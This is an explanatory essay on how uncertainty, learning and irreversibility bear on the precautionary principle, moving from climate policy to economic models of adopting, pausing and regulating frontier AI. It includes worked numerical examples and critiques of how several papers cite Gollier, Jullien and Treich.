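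Ambiguity aversion may have little practical effect in any case. Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, calculated the optimal carbon tax in a model where society is unsure how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and learns about this over time. Ambiguity aversion hardly changed the tax along the optimal path. Its effect was larger when the atmosphere already contained far more carbon than was optimal, but even then it was not the dominant influence. This is one model of one problem, but it suggests that ambiguity aversion alone cannot justify a much stricter climate policy.

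### Markets and separate countries

Real decisions usually involve competing firms or separate governments, which have weaker reasons to be cautious than the model's single decision-maker. In the land example, an owner who waits to learn may get nothing if a rival can develop the site first. Competition can therefore make waiting worthless to the owner even though society would still gain from the delay.

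Countries that share the atmosphere face a similar problem. Suppose ten identical countries could each make a cut that costs 1 and prevents damage worth 5, spread equally among them. Each country gains only 0.5 from its own cut, so none acts, even though all would be better off if they all did. A country that emits less now also lets the others emit more later, so they share the benefit of keeping options open. These are reasons for regulation and treaties even when learning has no effect on the right amount of precaution, or lowers it.

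### A rule to restrain decision-makers

Gollier and colleagues close by suggesting, without developing the idea, that the precautionary principle may protect society against opportunistic decision-makers whom it cannot fully monitor. This would fill a gap in their own account, because a law requiring precaution is useful only if decision-makers would otherwise take too little. The decision-maker in their model already takes learning and irreversibility into account and chooses the best policy, so such a law would change nothing. Martimort and Guillouet (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, make this point about all such theories.

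Martimort and Guillouet treat the precautionary principle as a fixed cap on an activity for a set period, citing Switzerland's four-year ban on genetically modified crops in 2017 as an example. In their model, the activity brings a steady benefit, but its accumulated total may pass a tipping point, after which an irreversible catastrophe becomes more likely. If society knows where the tipping point is, or can tell when it has passed that point, the best plan at the start is still the best plan later, and a cap only delays useful activity. If society cannot tell, a decision-maker would like to promise future restraint but will later prefer to break the promise. An early cap can then help, provided society is unlikely to pass the tipping point early on. The conflict is between the same decision-maker's choices at different times, so it can arise without dishonesty or lobbying.

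The version in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) is closer to the original suggestion, because a series of officials with mistaken beliefs makes the decisions. Society may or may not have passed the tipping point, and each year without a catastrophe is evidence that it has not. Suppose society initially sees a 50 per cent chance that it has passed the tipping point, in which case catastrophe would arrive at a rate of 10 per cent a year. After ten years without a catastrophe, it should lower that chance to about 27 per cent. But each new official ignores this record and starts again from a fixed belief.

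Officials who are too pessimistic in this model are not cautious enough. Restraint can't prevent anything once the tipping point has passed, so officials who think it has probably passed see less reason to hold back. Guillouet and Martimort show that a brief cap on early activity then improves welfare if the possible tipping point is either very near or very far away. If officials are too optimistic, the same formula can imply a minimum level of activity instead. Lawmakers would therefore need to know which way officials are biased to choose between a cap and a floor. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that independent agencies with long horizons would need either one less.

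Decision-makers can also be too cautious without any legal rule. In *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024), later decision-makers cannot observe whether their predecessors departed from the expected path. They assume that past activity was low, conclude that the tipping point probably still lies ahead, and keep activity below the best level. According to the summary of the December 2024 version, this mistake has only "minor consequences on welfare", but the abstract of the February 2026 revision omits this finding. The finding concerns decision-makers who keep adjusting as the stock grows. A fixed legal cap cannot adjust, so it could reduce welfare considerably more.

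## How the argument is used about frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models. Developers and regulators expect to know more about their dangers in a few years, but disagree about whether that is a reason to hold back now. At least two papers on AI cite Gollier, Jullien and Treich's paper. Similar reasoning about learning and irreversibility appears in two economic models and a policy essay that don't cite it.

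Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, makes the fuller use of the 2000 paper. The innovation principle is a rule promoted by European industry groups, under which regulators should fully assess how any measure would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both ask the regulator to count the costs of two possible errors: banning a safe technology and allowing a harmful one. The regulator should ban the technology if the evidence is sufficiently more typical of a harmful technology than of a safe one. In Kaivanto's model, the ratio of the two likelihoods must exceed

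(probability safe ÷ probability harmful) × (cost of wrongly banning ÷ cost of wrongly allowing)

where each cost is the extra cost of the error compared with the right decision.

Suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the loss is 4 from wrongly banning it and 16 from wrongly allowing it. The threshold is then 4 × 4/16 = 1. Kaivanto adds quasi-option value to the loss from wrongly allowing a harmful technology, since society then gives up the chance to decide later with better science. If this value is 4, the threshold falls to 4 × 4/20 = 0.8, and the regulator should ban the technology even on some evidence that points slightly towards safety. But if people can learn about a technology only by using it, a mistaken ban also deprives society of knowledge, which should be counted in the loss from wrongly banning and raises the threshold again.

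Most of Kaivanto's argument concerns how much precaution is right. When scientific evidence barely distinguishes harmful technologies from safe ones, even a modest difference between the expected loss from approving a harmful technology and the expected loss from banning a safe one can justify an immediate ban or immediate approval. This can happen even if nobody expects the science to improve and the quasi-option value is therefore zero.

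Kaivanto's summary of the 2000 paper makes its result look more general than it is. It presents either the condition on prudence or limits on the kind of risk as enough to ensure that learning favours caution, when the paper requires both. Proposition 2 shows that P ≥ 2A does not guarantee this for every risk, and Propositions 3 and 4 keep that condition and add a restriction on the risk. Restricting the risk is not enough on its own either. In the worked example above, the harm had only two possible levels and nobody could remove the stock, yet with γ = 2 the prospect of learning raised early use from 2.9 to 3.1.

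The other citing paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), models rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence. It credits Gollier and colleagues, along with the economist Martin Weitzman, with showing that deep uncertainty about catastrophe warrants "aggressive precaution" because expected-utility calculations break down. This misdescribes the 2000 paper, which uses expected utility throughout and reaches only conditional conclusions about precaution.

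### Learning in the laboratory and learning from use

Economists disagree mainly about how society will find out whether AI is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns this as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors using it will not be able to switch back. Society grows more optimistic with each year that passes without a disaster, however few sectors have adopted the technology, so this is independent learning.

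Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual. In their illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one falls to about 8 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth delays full adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it.

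These dates depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one. At the slower growth rate, the formula implies that the first sector should switch after about 18 years, when the new technology is only 11 per cent more productive. A technology that was already far more productive should spread sooner.

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans 2025) assumes instead that people learn about the harms of AI by using it. This generally favours faster adoption, because harms then come to light sooner, and the case is stronger if society can reverse adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's both assume that society is risk-neutral, so prudence and γ play no part. Any caution that learning creates in these models comes from irreversibility, as in Arrow and Fisher's land example. Neither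 Acemoglu and Lensman nor Gans's January 2024 draft cites the 2000 paper.

A simple case of Gans's two-period model shows how much depends on the type of learning. Full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period. There is a 20 per cent chance that AI is harmful, in which case full adoption also does damage of 4 in each period. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first, and society can't reduce adoption later. Let x be the share of possible adoption that takes place in the first period.

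Without learning, each unit of adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 per period, so society should adopt fully and immediately.

Now suppose laboratory research has a 68.5 per cent chance of revealing the harm, if there is one, before the second period. Early adoption still gains 0.2 per unit in the first period. But there is a 13.7 per cent chance that AI is harmful and society finds out, in which case each unit already in place loses 3 in the second period. The discounted expected loss is 0.9 × 0.137 × 3 = 0.37, which exceeds 0.2, so society should adopt nothing until the results arrive.

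If people learn only from use, the chance of revealing the harm is x itself. The expected value over both periods is

0.18 + 0.74x − 0.54x²

More early adoption makes society more likely to discover the harm in time to stop further adoption, but it also leaves more harmful AI in place. The best x is 0.74/1.08, or about 0.685. Society is therefore as likely to discover the harm as in the laboratory case, but the best amount of early adoption is very different. The table also shows the reversible case and a case with a slightly higher chance of harm, at which AI is not worth adopting without learning.

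| Chance of harm | Can society reverse adoption? | No learning | Independent learning | Learning from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | No | 1 | 0 | 0.685 |
| 26% | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 26% | No | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary from Economic Policy, says that learning from use turns the precautionary argument "on its head". This is true of the 26 per cent rows, where society should adopt AI partly as an experiment, but not of the second row, where the prospect of learning from use still lowers early adoption from 1 to 0.685. Gans likewise finds that learning should make an optimistic society more cautious if adoption is irreversible.

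With these numbers, the experiment is worthwhile up to a 39 per cent chance of harm if society can reverse adoption, but only between 25 and about 28.5 per cent if it cannot. The 2024 draft puts the first limit at 61 per cent because its formula has a sign error. Its formula for partial adoption is also wrong, giving 0.944 in the second row where the model's equations give 0.685.

Societies learn about harm from both laboratory research and use. Suppose the chance of harm is 20 per cent, adoption is irreversible, and research has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the harm, while use may reveal what research misses. The best level of early adoption is then 0.37. If research were the only source of knowledge and had less than a 37 per cent chance of revealing the harm, society should adopt fully at once. The practical disagreement is therefore largely about how much laboratories can find out.

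### Does waiting bring knowledge?

Gans thinks laboratories can detect AI's direct effects but will miss those that depend on how people respond. For example, a test may show that a chatbot can write a student's essay, but not how schools and students will adapt over several years. Acemoglu and Lensman in effect reply that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Both claims are plausible, but they apply to different harms.

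Building a frontier AI model also differs from releasing it. Researchers can test for some dangerous abilities without releasing a model to the public, but they need a capable model to study. Delaying release would therefore preserve this kind of learning, while halting development might slow it.

Learning from use helps a regulator only if companies report what they find. If a company kept quiet about harm its system had caused, the government could not act on it, and other people might keep using the system.

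Even when waiting brings knowledge, that knowledge may not last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause for safety research at different points in AI development. Pausing early protects more of the later development, but research on more capable models may be more productive, and findings about current models may not apply to later ones. If half of the knowledge survives each unit of progress, only a quarter survives two units. Pausing first is best if safety research is equally productive at every stage and its results carry over fully. Otherwise, the best time to pause depends on the size of these effects.

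The model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by doing, and restraint today preserves the option of halting later if the technology proves too dangerous. Yet the paper calls the 2023 open letter seeking a pause on giant AI experiments "premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. A good outcome is some evidence that the risk was small, but it doesn't show whether taking the risk was wise. In Gans's example, a society that adopted AI fully without waiting for laboratory results would have made a mistake, even though it would find AI harmless four times out of five.

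A limited trial may give society much of the knowledge that a full release would, at less risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and testing in a sandbox, a controlled setting for experiments. After a test, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Kaivanto also favours sandboxes for specific applications but considers them ill-suited to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many applications run. Such a model has so many possible uses that nobody can credibly estimate the losses from wrongly allowing or banning it.

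### Can society undo a release?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, anyone can keep a copy and go on using it. Even hosted models can become hard to withdraw once institutions rely on them. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after discovering that the models harm learning.

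This is a stronger kind of irreversibility than the one in the 2000 paper, where society can always stop using the product and is left only with what remains of past use. In the two AI models, sectors that cannot switch back must keep using a harmful technology. Proposition 5 therefore does not carry over directly to published weights, although the same reason for caution applies.

Precautions against AI may be hard to undo as well. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI announced in April 2026, Winter and Bullock warn that early regulation could lock in badly designed rules or drive development to countries with less oversight. They propose that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate later. Their measures include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, testing before deployment and better security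 for model weights. They argue that governments cannot wait until the risks are clear, because this capacity takes too long to build. The condensed version of the essay does not cite the 2000 paper.

The proposal resembles quasi-option value in that it values keeping later choices open. But the landowner in Arrow and Fisher's model does this by not developing the land, whereas Winter and Bullock would let AI development continue. Their approach therefore depends on whether governments could stop or reverse a harmful use. In Gans's example, with a 20 per cent chance of harm and learning from use, being able to reverse adoption raises the expected value of the best policy from 0.43 to 0.92. Capacity to regulate would be worth a great deal if it gave society that ability, but much less for a model whose weights were already public.

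### Extinction and lost consumption

Gollier and colleagues measure harm as lost consumption, which describes human extinction poorly. With power utility and γ of 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If extinction counted as zero consumption, society would have to reject every activity that had any chance of causing it. With γ below 1, utility at zero consumption is finite, but its value depends on how people feel about income, not on the worth of survival. Extinction would also leave nobody to use what society had learned, so learning from use can help against extinction only if smaller accidents give warning first.

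Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) treats extinction separately from consumption. As Acemoglu and Lensman describe it, AI in Jones's model raises economic growth but has a small probability of killing everyone. Whether society should use AI depends heavily on relative risk aversion and on whether the utility of consumption has an upper limit.

As a simplified case, suppose AI would multiply everyone's consumption by 10 if humanity survived, and people value a year of life at six times their current annual consumption. With γ = 0.5, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 42 per cent. The limit falls to 28 per cent with γ = 1 and to 13 per cent with γ = 2. When γ is 2, extra consumption loses value so quickly that even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only about 14 per cent.

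A higher γ therefore makes society more cautious in this example, while in the reversible Gollier–Jullien–Treich model, the prospect of learning leads society to use more now if γ is above 1. The results are compatible because Jones asks how much risk is worth taking for a given gain, while the Gollier–Jullien–Treich model describes how the prospect of learning changes the decision. A society with γ = 2 could be very cautious about AI, but slightly less cautious than it would be if it didn't expect better science.

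Legal arguments for precaution about extinction also usually rest on the size of the possible harm. For example, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life oblige states under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Their argument does not depend on the prospect of learning, so the five propositions neither support nor weaken it.

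### Rival companies and countries

The models so far describe what a single decision-maker should do, but several companies and governments are developing frontier AI. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a risky technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. In Gans's irreversible example with laboratory learning, society should wait, but a firm that bore only half the damage would adopt fully at once. It would gain 0.6 per unit from early adoption and expect to lose only about 0.12 if the research revealed harm. A tax could correct this, or a rule delaying adoption in the sectors where the possible damage is greatest.

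The problem is harder for governments because no authority can tax or restrain them all. Responding to Acemoglu and Lensman's working paper, Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) argued that the case for moving faster is stronger if rival nations have "less aligned" values. If a rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway, a country that holds back may still have very little left to decide later. This weakens the case for holding back alone but not for an agreement between countries.

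Gans points out that countries learn from one another's experience with AI, so each has less reason to run its own experiments. Countries may therefore experiment too little, even while competition for profit or power pushes them to adopt AI too quickly.
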